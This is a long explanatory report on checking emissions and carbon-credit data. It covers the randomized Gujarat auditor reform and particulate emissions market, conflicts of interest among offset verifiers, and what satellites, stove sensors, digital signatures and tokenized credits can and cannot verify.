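Public air monitors in the US show what can happen when missing data carries little penalty. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of having switched off during a traffic jam in 2013. They found that the monitor took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They also tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. They considered estimating the missing values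 as one remedy, since this would reduce the benefit of leaving gaps.

Substitute values don't correct a monitor that is running but reads too low. US plants must adjust readings of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and gas flow when tests reveal a bias, and the flow adjustment also corrects the calculated carbon dioxide. The strongest of these tests is the annual comparison with reference equipment, but it covers only a short period that the plant knows about in advance. Independent evidence of how accurate monitors are during the rest of the year is hard to find. The close match between satellite and stack data at the most isolated Chinese plants is evidence only about changes in emissions, because a monitor that always read 20% too low would have recorded the same percentage fall.

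## Gujarat: changing who pays and checks the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has tested two ways to get more accurate pollution figures from factories. The first changed who chose, paid and checked the plants' auditors. The second put continuous monitors in smokestacks and made plants hold tradable permits for the emissions recorded. Neither covered carbon dioxide, but researchers randomly chose which plants moved to each new system, so the evidence of its effects is unusually strong.

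### Audits that cost less than the work

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

An auditor in this position loses business by reporting bad news, especially if other plants hear that it is strict. To guard against this, the scheme required auditors to have scientific qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, and it barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void its reports on other plants.

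Audit prices suggest that these safeguards did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and plants and auditors said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price, an auditor could not have taken all the required samples without losing money. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

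### Four changes for half of the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them kept the old system. The other 233 had new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
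3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

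To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided the difference by that pollutant's standard deviation, and averaged the results. One weakness of this formula is that too high a reading for one pollutant could cancel out too low a reading for another.

Audit firms could still work for the other plants on the old terms. In 2010, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once.

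### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particulate matter (fine dust and droplets in the stack gas). They reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges back-check a sample of plants under the old system too. Only 19% of these readings fell in the narrow band, and 59% were above the limit. The back-checks should have found the same cluster if plants were spending just enough on pollution control to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet.

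The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to flatter a client would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, but one who had taken no sample might report a figure just under the limit for every plant, because doing so was cheap and unlikely to attract attention. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors fabricated data, at least for particulate matter.

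| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, by back-checkers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' average error, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Auditors still reported far more plants as just below the limit than the back-checkers did.

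Advance notice of audits might explain some of the gap under the old system, but probably not most of it. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, so even an honest auditor could have recorded a lower reading than an unannounced back-check. But plants under the new system also knew their audit dates, and most of the gap disappeared there.

When Duflo and colleagues compared each audit firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system than under the old one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement either.

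### The effect on pollution

In a survey about six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other group of plants. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, although that estimate is only weakly significant by itself. Air pollution was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which could be due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the other group also contributed to the average effect, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

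The regulator's penalties explain this pattern fairly well. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when the plant was above 10 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The cost figure includes pollution-control equipment but not the expense of running it.

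### Which part of the reform mattered

Every plant under the new system received the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of its parts. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

The timing of a rise in reported pollution provides some indirect evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been falling during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The other plants showed no such jump. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at that point, and the number of firms taking part in the new system rose from 18 to 27 in 2010, so the jump may have had other causes.

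Back-checks alone probably also improved reporting. Near the end of the experiment, audit firms that had just had a client back-checked under the old system began reporting more accurately for their other clients under that system, apparently because they realised those plants might be checked too.

The parts of the reform also depend on one another. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no back-checks can keep the extra money without doing more work. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will keep finding work even if back-checks sometimes expose it. Random assignment will not produce measurements if the fee is too low to pay for them. The failures of China's government-paid verifiers are consistent with this reasoning.

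### A market run on smokestack monitors

The second experiment took visiting auditors out of the emissions calculation. In 2019 the same regulator launched a market in particulate emissions around Surat. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) evaluate the market in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* and describe it as the first of its kind in the world.

The regulator ordered 318 large coal-burning plants to install continuous emissions monitors (CEMS). Of these, 162 were randomly assigned to the market, and 156 stayed under the old rules. On a visit, an inspector measures the concentration of dust in the gas for half an hour, but the monitors recorded the total mass a plant emitted, which matters more for the air people breathe.

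The regulator capped the combined emissions of the plants in the market. It gave away 80% of the permits, in proportion to each plant's potential emissions, and auctioned the rest weekly. Plants could then trade permits with each other. At the end of each compliance period, which lasted four to six weeks, a plant without enough permits paid a fine based on its shortfall. The regulator fined a couple of plants after the first period, which showed that it meant to enforce the rules.

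The evaluation covered ten compliance periods between September 2019 and April 2021, with a break for a COVID-19 lockdown.

- **Compliance:** Plants held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market, 66% had met the concentration limits. The two figures measure different things, since a dirty plant can meet its obligation in a market by buying permits.
- **Emissions:** Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. The range depends on how the researchers filled gaps in the monitoring data.
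- **Costs:** Controlling a given amount of pollution cost an estimated 11% less. The researchers inferred this from 8,433 bids to buy and sell permits.

Emissions fell partly because of trading and partly because the cap turned out to be stricter than the old rules. The regulator tightened the cap further when low permit prices showed that plants could cut pollution cheaply.

Getting good data took a long time. India had no technical standards for such monitors in 2010, so a national panel that included one of the researchers drafted them in 2013. The regulator then had to test the devices on a large scale, and a new industry had to develop to install and maintain them. Putting monitors on both groups of plants also let the researchers measure both in the same way.

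Plants in the market, however, had more reason to tamper with their monitors than plants under the old rules. They paid for every kilogram recorded, whereas the regulator could not use monitor readings as the legal basis for penalising a plant under the old rules. The estimate of 20% to 30% relies on the monitors being equally accurate in both groups.

Other places are copying the design. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat is setting up a second particulate market in Ahmedabad and that neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide. It also quotes a more cautious observer, Ganesan, who thought it might be years before cap-and-trade made an appreciable difference in India.

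### Who hires verifiers in carbon markets

Voluntary carbon markets still work much like Gujarat's old audit system. Developers hire a verifier from a registry-approved list, according to the climate news outlet Drilled. *The carbon offset industry on trial* (2026), an opinion piece from the Dutch research group SOMO, reports that developers still typically paid their auditors as of October 2026.

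Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, argue that verifiers paid this way cannot guarantee the quality of credits, both because they fear losing clients and because they unconsciously tend to read ambiguous evidence in the client's favour. That tendency probably matters more for carbon credits than it did in Gujarat. A dust reading leaves little room for interpretation, but a carbon verifier may have to judge whether a landowner would otherwise have cleared a forest.

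Of 33 Verra-approved auditors, 21 had worked on at least one of 95 Verra projects that earlier research or investigations had found to be seriously over-credited. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports the same result as 64% of approved auditors still active in December 2024.

The number shows that the failures went beyond a few careless firms. It doesn't show how much of each firm's work was poor, or that the method of payment caused the failures, because there was no comparison group of firms paid differently. The sample also can't be used to estimate how often verifiers refuse projects, since it contains only projects they approved. Even a true refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a strict verifier may refuse few projects if it makes developers correct their figures first, or if the worst projects go to other verifiers.

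Verra and the verifiers' trade association replied, and REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reproduces the researchers' answers to them. Verra said its oversight of auditors was robust and pointed to its newer methodologies. Giles and Coglianese countered that Verra's income rises with the number of credits, which gives it a poor incentive to make auditors stricter.

The trade association accused the researchers of selective sampling, although the researchers had said that the 95 projects were not representative. It also argued that verifiers only check whether a project follows the rules, and that issuing credits is "the responsibility of the program operator". That describes the job fairly, but it also means a verifier's approval is much weaker evidence that a credit represents a real tonne than sellers tend to tell buyers.

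### Accreditation and reputation as discipline

Defenders of the present system also argue that accreditation and reputation keep verifiers honest, because a firm caught approving false figures could lose all its business. The strength of this deterrent depends on the chance of being caught and on how much business the firm would lose by being strict. Suppose a verifier has 20 equally profitable clients and would lose them all if caught approving an inflated report. If rejecting the report would lose it only that client, rejection is more profitable when the chance of exposure is above 5%. If word would spread that the firm is strict and half its clients would leave, the chance of exposure must be above 50%.

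Gujarat's auditors already needed certificates and could lose them, but 29% of their readings still falsely showed compliance. The threat of losing a certificate had little effect when nobody repeated the measurements. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, so reputation did have some value. They also cite research on two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

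Accreditation can also fail because the accreditor does not check the auditors' work, as in the German fuel scheme. In recent reforms, China added criminal penalties and Germany added a second audit firm for each project. The second firm could catch the first one's errors, but the same client paid both.

### What Gujarat's reform could fix elsewhere

A standard body could copy the audit reform by charging every developer a fixed fee, assigning verifiers at random and paying a second firm to repeat part of the work. For cookstoves, the second firm would visit a sample of the same homes. In the earlier example, the developer claimed that 45,000 stoves were in use when the true number was 30,000. Correcting that figure would cut the credits from 94,500 to 63,000 a year. The evidence supported only 21,000, so the over-crediting ratio would fall from 4.5 to 3. The remaining excess comes from the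 estimates of wood saved and regrowth, which home visits cannot verify.

The reform would suit a power plant much better than a forest project, where most of the over-crediting comes from the baseline. For it to work at a power plant, the back-checkers would have to take their own coal samples.

Differences in enforcement and cost also limit the comparison. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, while a standard body can only withhold or cancel credits, though that seriously threatens a business that sells nothing else. Sending back-checkers to remote villages or forests would probably cost more than visiting factories around two cities. Complex projects take time to understand, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that their auditors may need assignments longer than a year. They also warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer than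 the two years of the study.

Who assigns the verifiers also matters. A standard body that earns a fee per credit may prefer to list lenient firms, and choosing at random from a lenient list will not help much. A regulator or an independent fund would have less reason to favor lenient firms.

The Surat market is an even less direct guide to carbon credits because it had no baselines to estimate. It is better evidence that cap-and-trade can work in countries with weak regulators, which many economists had doubted.

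### Deloitte as buyer and adviser

People who help write the rules can also have conflicts of interest. On December 2, 2026, the European Commission announced the first purchases through its Buyers' Club for carbon removals, which take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it. The Brussels Times' *€120m pledged for carbon removal in EU-backed private sector push* (2026) reports signed and planned deals by 24 companies for more than 390,000 tonnes, at an average of about €300 a tonne.

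Two days later, Euronews' *Deloitte's dual role raises conflict-of-interest concerns in EU carbon market* (2026) reported that the consultancy Deloitte was buying EU-certified removals while advising the Commission on how businesses could use them. The concern is that a buyer could push for rules that benefit it, such as generous ones on what companies may claim. Because Deloitte was reported to be a buyer and an adviser, the issue is influence over policy rather than miscounted tonnes.

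The adviser's role has drawn criticism before. *Corporate workshop plants the seeds for greenwashing* (Ramón Hernández, 2025) describes a workshop that Deloitte ran for the Commission on credits for carbon farming, such as storing carbon in soil. Ramón Hernández, who works for Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that opposes offsetting, complained that most speakers came from companies and that the audience had little chance to challenge them. According to Carbon Gap, a group that promotes carbon removal, Deloitte later presented design options for a carbon farming branch of the Buyers' Club, including "buyer-led governance supported by the Commission".

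An adviser that knows the market can be useful, and buying removals is one way to learn about it. Deloitte may also have some interest in strict rules, because a company that has paid a high price for durable removals could lose out if cheap, doubtful credits let its competitors make the same claims. But the Commission cannot easily tell which interest is behind a recommendation. It could require Deloitte to disclose its purchases, or bar an adviser from buying removals until the rules are final.

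Randomly assigning verifiers would not address this conflict, and the rules could also limit what an independent verifier can check. Ramón Hernández objected that the draft carbon farming methodologies of 2025 did not prescribe specific models and hardly required measurements on the ground. If the final rules are similar, a back-checker will have few measurements to repeat.

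## What satellites and digital monitoring can and cannot verify

Satellite images allow people to take measurements of a site without a contract with the developer or permission to enter. Connected sensors in kitchens and boilers provide frequent readings that no interviewer has to collect. Companies combine the two with software and sell the result as digital MRV, which replaces manual records and paper reports.

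How useful each technique is depends on which term in the emissions or credit formula it measures, because measuring one term precisely does not correct an error in another.

| Technique | What it records | Term it informs | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Tree cover | Forest lost inside the project | Carbon per hectare; loss without the project |
| Radar and lasers | Echoes from wood and ground | Carbon per hectare | Field plots that convert echoes into tonnes |
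| Gas-sensing satellites | Gas in a column of air | Emissions during the pass | Wind speed; emissions between passes |
| Stove meters | Energy used, or hours of heat | Use of the new stove | Wood burned without the project; share not regrown |
| Signed records and blockchains | Who sent a figure, and its later history | None | The figure itself |

### Forest area and carbon per hectare

The emissions from clearing a forest are roughly

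hectares cleared × carbon per hectare × 44/12

Satellites measure forest clearing well. A cleared patch changes colour between two images, and anyone can repeat the comparison. Thin or degraded forest is harder to classify, which caused much of the dispute over maps in the REDD+ studies.

Researchers have to infer carbon per hectare. Foresters fell and weigh a sample of trees, then fit an equation that predicts a tree's weight from its height and trunk thickness. They apply the equation to trees in field plots, and researchers look for a relationship between the resulting estimates and the satellite's readings of the same plots.

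Laser instruments such as NASA's GEDI, on the International Space Station, time pulses of light that bounce off the treetops and the ground. The difference between the two return times gives the height of the trees, but only in spots about 25 metres across, with gaps in between. Radar can cover the gaps by sending out radio waves and recording their echo, even at night or through cloud. Short waves bounce off leaves and twigs, while longer ones reach the trunks and large branches, where most of the carbon is. More wood generally produces a stronger echo, up to a limit that the European Space Agency puts at about 400 tonnes of biomass per hectare for existing radars. Some tropical forests exceed that limit.

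Two radar missions launched in 2025 use longer waves. One is NISAR, a joint mission of NASA and India's space agency. NASA's *NISAR L-Band Data Released, Expanding Record of Surface Changes* (2026) describes its first large data release. The other is ESA's Biomass, the first satellite in orbit to use waves of about 70 centimetres (Scipal, Albinet and colleagues, *BIOMASS*, 2026).

| | NISAR | Biomass |
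|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 30, 2025 | April 29, 2025 |
| Wavelength | 25 cm | About 70 cm |
| Coverage | Same place twice every 12 days | Whole mapped area in 504 days, later in 273 |
| Data released | Calibrated images from June 17, 2026 onwards; earlier ones due by the end of 2026 | Open to the public since January 2026 |

NISAR can help date a clearing to within days, and Biomass is better suited to measuring how much wood was there. Neither mission has finished calibrating and checking its products. The Alaska Satellite Facility's *Available NISAR Data* still labels the calibrated NISAR products "provisional". Scipal and colleagues report that the Biomass radar met its performance goals in early tests, but the maps of forest carbon still need checking against field sites. A partner project plans 100 such sites in the tropics. Biomass also can't transmit within sight of US military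 radars that track objects in space, so it can't map most of North America and Europe, including California's credited forests.

The accuracy target for the Biomass satellite is an error of 20% for each 4-hectare square. Suppose a forest holds 300 tonnes of dry wood per hectare. ESA (2026) counts half of the biomass as carbon, so each hectare stores 150 tonnes of carbon, equivalent to 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A 20% error is 60 tonnes of wood per hectare. If somebody clears the square, the loss of 300 tonnes per hectare will be obvious. If the trees instead grow by 5 tonnes per hectare a year, they will gain 25 tonnes in five years, which is much less than the error of about 85 tonnes (60 × √2) in the difference between two maps.

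Averaging over a large area removes most of the random error in satellite estimates of forest carbon. A project of 100,000 hectares contains 25,000 squares of four hectares each, and if their errors were independent, the average would be accurate to about 0.1%. But averaging does not remove errors that affect every square in the same way. If researchers fitted the equation used to estimate carbon to a different type of forest, the estimates for all the squares might be 10% too high, and so would the average.

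Young, sparse forests are especially difficult to measure by satellite. NISAR aims to measure wood to within 20 tonnes per hectare in forests that hold less than 100 tonnes per hectare. Regrowth in Australia's credit scheme should count as forest once it has stored 13 to 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, which is about 7 to 11 tonnes of wood. Because that is less than the error, NISAR can't confirm whether a particular hectare has grown the trees it was credited with, though averages over whole projects may be informative.

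Measuring area alone can also be misleading. A study led by Katja Kowalski of the Technical University of Munich, described in the ESA Climate Office's *What is driving record forest biomass loss across Europe?*, found that each hectare of disturbed forest in Europe has lost 46% more biomass since 2018 than in any comparable period on record, because the damage has increasingly hit old, dense forests. An inventory that assumed a fixed amount of carbon per hectare would have missed this increase.

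### From a plume to an emission rate

Gas-sensing satellites measure sunlight reflected from the ground. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths, so the missing light indicates how much of the gas is in the column of air below. Downwind of a smokestack, the column contains more gas than the air on either side, and

emission rate = excess gas in the column × wind speed × plume width

The coal plant in the earlier example emits 235 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour, or about 65 kilograms a second. If the wind blows at 5 metres a second and the plume is 2,000 metres wide, each square metre of the plume holds an extra 6.5 grams (0.0065 × 5 × 2,000 = 65). An analyst starts with the 6.5 grams and uses the wind speed and plume width to calculate the 65 kilograms a second. If the analyst assumed a wind speed of 5 metres a second but it was actually 6, the result would be 17% too low.

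Carbon dioxide is hard to detect because the column of air above each square metre of ground already holds about 6.6 kilograms of it. The plume adds only 0.1%, or roughly 0.4 parts per million (ppm), while a single reading from NASA's current carbon dioxide satellites is precise to about 1 ppm. Plants and soil also constantly absorb and release the gas. Air contains far less methane, so a leak of just 5 tonnes an hour in the same conditions would raise the amount of methane in the column by about 1.3%. Sulphur dioxide stands out even more because clean air has almost none, which is why the study of Chinese smokestack monitors could compare their readings with satellite data.

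If the images are sharp enough, analysts can add up the excess gas in the whole plume, multiply it by the wind speed and divide by the plume's length. There is more than one way to do this:

- *Satellite observations of nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production* (2026), a study of factories that make an ingredient of nylon, uses the wind speed 10 metres above the ground and the longest dimension of the plume.
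- *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025) uses the square root of the plume's area as its length. It also converts the wind speed *U* into an "effective" speed, which is 0.37*U* + 0.70 for the Italian satellite PRISMA.

Suppose a plume 1,500 metres long and 300 metres wide contains 500 kilograms of excess gas, and the wind blows at 3 metres a second. The first method gives 3.6 tonnes an hour and the second gives 4.9. This comparison is a little unfair, because the second method's wind formula comes from simulations for methane and a particular instrument. But a seller who could choose between methods after seeing the results could gain a lot. The nitrous oxide study calculates its margin of error by repeating the estimate 1,000 times with random changes to the image and the wind. That is sensible for errors in the image and the wind,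 but it doesn't cover the choice of formula.

### How well satellites measure power plants

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Satellites Underestimate Power Plant CO₂ Emissions by 70%, Study Reveals* (2025) summarises an assessment of 1,060 US power plants. Existing satellites captured only 29% of the plants' total emissions, give or take 12 percentage points. Most of the shortfall comes from plants that the satellites fail to detect, so the headline does not mean that they put each plant's emissions 70% too low. The satellites perform poorly on coal plants under 900 megawatts, which make up 94% of the coal plants.

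Estimates for the largest plants are better but still rough. GPS Daily's *Satellite successfully monitors power plant CO2 emissions from space* describes a study of six Chinese coal plants, each above 3,000 megawatts. The uncertainty for a single plume ranged from 8% to 42%, mostly because of the wind. The study used only 14 plumes, although its data covered seven years for one satellite and two for another.

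A later project estimated daily emissions from 14 large coal plants around the world (Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists Develop High-precision Methods to Track Global CO2 Emissions from Power Plants* (2025)). Its correlation coefficients ranged from 0.49 to 0.86. The academy describes these as strong, but a correlation of 0.49 leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The academy attributes disagreements with existing databases mainly to the databases' outdated emission factors. That may be right, but one of the plants is in the United States, where a comparison with the plant's own stack monitor would be a stronger test.

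Satellites can avoid some of these problems by measuring nitrogen oxides, which burning coal produces along with carbon dioxide and which are much easier to detect and can be detected more often. Researchers worked out the ratio of the two gases at each of 15 large US coal plants, then used daily satellite readings of nitrogen oxides to estimate carbon dioxide. The average error in the annual estimates fell from 45.8% to 13.0%, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025). These plants each emitted an average of about 11 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, over five times as much as the plant in the example.

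The ratio used to estimate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its nitrogen oxides acts as an emission factor, and it holds only while the plant's equipment stays the same. If the operator installs a better filter for nitrogen oxides, the carbon dioxide estimate will fall even though the plant burns as much coal as before.

Satellite estimates with an error of 13% can detect large underreporting but will usually miss small underreporting. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 13%, and a regulator investigates every plant whose satellite estimate is more than 26% above its reported figure. The regulator will almost certainly investigate a plant that reports half of its emissions. A plant that reports 5% too little, like the one with the false coal test, has only a 6% or 7% chance of being investigated, compared with about 2% for an honest plant.

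Europe's three CO2M satellites, designed to measure emissions from human activity, are intended to do better. The programme is late. In its April 2025 summary, the academy expected a launch that year, but Meijer and Lang (2026), in *CO2M*, put the first launch at the end of 2027. Durand, Ouslimani and colleagues (2026), in *Progress of CO2M implementation, the Copernicus mission for monitoring anthropogenic carbon dioxide*, report that engineers were still building and testing the first two satellites. A French forerunner, MicroCarb, has been in orbit since July 2025, according to Europe's weather satellite agency (EUMETSAT, 2025).

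CO2M should be precise to 0.7 ppm, and it will also measure nitrogen dioxide to help locate plumes, but the academy expects it to detect only 52% of US power plant emissions. Three satellites will need four days to cover the globe, and cloud and haze will leave about 20% of observations usable, by Meijer and Lang's figures. Each plant would therefore get roughly 18 usable passes a year. If the plant's output typically differs from its annual average by 30%, and each estimate has a further error of 30%, the average of 18 passes will be off by about 10%. This assumes that the passes are a fair sample of the year. They will all be in the late morning, at times the operator can look up, so a plant that runs harder at night would look cleaner than it is.

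### Methane and the loss of MethaneSAT

Methane is the most promising gas for satellite checks, and it matters to carbon markets because landfill and oilfield projects earn credits for capturing it. Satellites can also check the emissions of whole countries, and *An audit from orbit* (2026), from Harvard University's Salata Institute, reports that satellite data suggest some countries miscount their methane.

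Failing to detect a leak is weak evidence that there is none. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) tests software that searches for plumes in images taken from aircraft. The software missed 34.6% of the plumes that were both small and faint, compared with 8.6% of small, more concentrated ones. The test included only plumes that the instrument could detect, so the true share of missed leaks would be higher.

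Satellites can also fail. The Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, launched MethaneSAT in March 2024 to measure methane from entire oil and gas regions, including the many small sources that add up across a region. Most other methane satellites either map the world coarsely or zoom in on large individual leaks. The mission was meant to last about five years, but controllers lost contact with the satellite in June 2025 and concluded that it had lost power and was probably unrecoverable. Its data from the first year are still useful, but they can't show whether an oilfield's emissions have changed since. A crediting scheme that depended on a single satellite would have lost its only independent check.

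### Climate TRACE and its critics

Most emission sources are too small for gas-sensing satellites to detect, so the Climate TRACE coalition estimates the activity that causes the emissions. It updates its data every month and listed about 2.8 million sources in August 2026 (Climate TRACE, 2026).

*Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) explains how Climate TRACE estimates emissions from power plants. Some plants have cooling towers or wet scrubbers that release visible clouds of water vapour. Software uses the clouds in satellite images to estimate how much electricity these plants generate. It was trained on plants in the US, Europe and Australia that report their output. Only 4% of plants worldwide have suitable structures, but those plants produce about 43% of the sector's carbon dioxide. For the others, Climate TRACE multiplies the plant's capacity by an average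 for its country and fuel.

Such averages can be useful for national totals, but they can't verify a particular plant's report. If the country's coal plants run at 50% of capacity on average, a plant that runs at 70% but reports 50% will match the estimate, while a plant that correctly reports 70% will look wrong.

Kevin Gurney, of Northern Arizona University, has tested Climate TRACE's estimates against Vulcan, a database from his own laboratory. Vulcan is still a reasonable benchmark because its power plant figures draw on data from the Environmental Protection Agency. For 1,726 US power plants, the two differed by 50% on average. Among the plants for which Climate TRACE had used averages, only 8.7% of estimates were within 20% of Vulcan's. Gurney called this "a very approximate method" in the university's *NAU scientist raises questions about Al Gore-founded global climate pollution database*.

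A second comparison, of road traffic emissions in 260 US urban areas, led to a public dispute. In *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions*, Gurney, Aslam and Dass (2026) found a mean difference of 70.4% between the Climate TRACE and Vulcan estimates for 2021. The paper's totals imply that the team divided each gap by the average of the two estimates and that Climate TRACE's total was about half of Vulcan's, so the figure doesn't mean that Climate TRACE missed 70% of the emissions. An earlier version of Climate TRACE's data, for a somewhat different set of areas, was about 77% higher than Vulcan's.

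Climate TRACE (2026) replied that the study used data from a two-month period in 2025 when Climate TRACE's own city figures contained a bug. It says it fixed the bug and documented the correction in May 2025, before the researchers submitted their paper, and that its current city figures differ from Vulcan's by 6% to 7% on average. If so, the 70% figure is out of date, and the researchers should have checked for a correction. The reply doesn't cover the power plants, for which Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular and power plant*, report that agreement improved in some ways and worsened in others in an updated comparison.

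Vulcan is also a weaker benchmark for traffic than for power plants, because its road emissions come largely from a government vehicle model. But whichever side is right about the current figures, Climate TRACE's estimate for a city could go from far above Vulcan's to about half of it between releases. A carbon market couldn't settle accounts with such data unless it specified the version in advance. Climate TRACE's public change log and archive of old versions at least let users spot these revisions.

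### Metered cookstoves

The most useful measurements of cookstoves are taken in the kitchen. An electric stove can record the energy it uses, and a sensor on a wood stove can detect when the stove is hot. Either device sends its readings over the mobile network to a server, which can calculate the credits automatically. This avoids copying errors and missing paperwork, which accounted for most of the problems that reviewers in Chongqing found in coal data.

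*Use of Remotely Reporting Electronic Sensors for Assessing Use of Water Filters and Cookstoves in Rwanda* (2013), by Thomas, Barstow and colleagues, describes a five-month trial of sensors on wood stoves and water filters. Health workers surveyed the households every month, and each household had sensors for about two weeks. In the surveys, 90.5% of households said they mainly used the new stove, while the sensors indicated 73.2%. The sensors also recorded about 40% fewer uses a week than the surveys suggested. If credits were proportional to uses, the surveys would have produced about 1.7 times as many credits as the sensor data.

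People may also cook differently when they know about a sensor. In a later trial in Rwanda, the team told only some households about the sensors. Those households used their water filters more at first, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they used their stoves.

A meter can correct the figures for how many stoves are in use and, if it measures energy, how much people cook on them. It can't record the fire that the family would otherwise have lit. Suppose an electric stove uses one kilowatt-hour a day and delivers 85% of the heat to the pot. To supply the same heat, an open fire would need about 720 kilograms of wood a year if it were 10% efficient, but only about 480 kilograms if it were 15% efficient. The developer can therefore claim to have saved 50% more wood by assuming the lower efficiency, even though the meter reading is the same. The calculation also assumes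 that every metered meal replaced one cooked on wood.

### What a digital signature proves

Many digital MRV systems sign their data. A sensor uses a secret number, called a private key, to compute a code, or signature, from each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the reading has changed. If nobody else has the private key, a valid signature therefore shows which device or person sent the reading and that it hasn't changed since.

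Prompt, tamper-evident digital records would make some of the methods in the earlier cases harder to use. Prosecutors allege that C-Quest Capital's managers had survey results altered after seeing them. If each interviewer's phone had signed the completed form and sent it to an outside server the same day, a later change would have been easy to detect. If a laboratory had to register each coal sample on arrival, the register would show when a year of supposedly monthly samples had arrived together.

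A signature can't show that a reading is correct. In Zibo, a boiler's monitor understated nitrogen oxides by 90%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point in its settings. If the monitor had signed its readings, it would have produced thousands of authentic readings that were all 90% too low. An interviewer can also sign a form for a home they never visited, and a laboratory can sign an accurate test of coal that the plant didn't burn.

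### The tokenised credits of 2021 and 2022

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, so no single party can easily rewrite it. Its supporters in carbon markets hoped it would prevent double selling and make ownership visible to everyone. The largest experiment began in October 2021, when a project called Toucan started turning Verra credits into digital tokens. Owners retired their credits in Verra's registry and received tokens they could trade on a blockchain. Another project, KlimaDAO, bought large numbers of these tokens to back its own currency. By the spring of 2022, owners had converted around 20 million credits.

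The ledger recorded each token's project, year and owner, and anyone could follow the trades. But buyers learned nothing new about the baseline from these records. If a forest project had earned four credits for every tonne it saved, each of its tokens represented a quarter of a tonne.

The design also encouraged people to bring in the worst credits. Toucan's main pool accepted almost any Verra credit for reductions made since 2008 and gave the same token for each. Owners of good credits could sell them for more elsewhere, so the pool mostly attracted credits that other buyers didn't want. CarbonPlan reported in *Zombies on the blockchain* (2022) that demand for tokens was reviving old projects whose credits had found few buyers.

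There was also confusion about what a token represented. The owners had retired the credits, yet the tokens kept trading as though the tonnes were still available. In May 2022, Verra banned the creation of tokens from retired credits. The blockchain had worked as designed, but its security could not settle the dispute, which was about what an entry in Verra's registry meant.

### Where outside checks help most

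Remote checks work best for claims about place and date. In the German scheme, a satellite image showed that a gas plant already existed, without any need for wind data or a model of tree growth. Image archives go back decades, so a developer's claimed construction date can still be checked years later. A standards body could check the location and starting condition of every project before issuing any credits, at little cost compared with a site visit.

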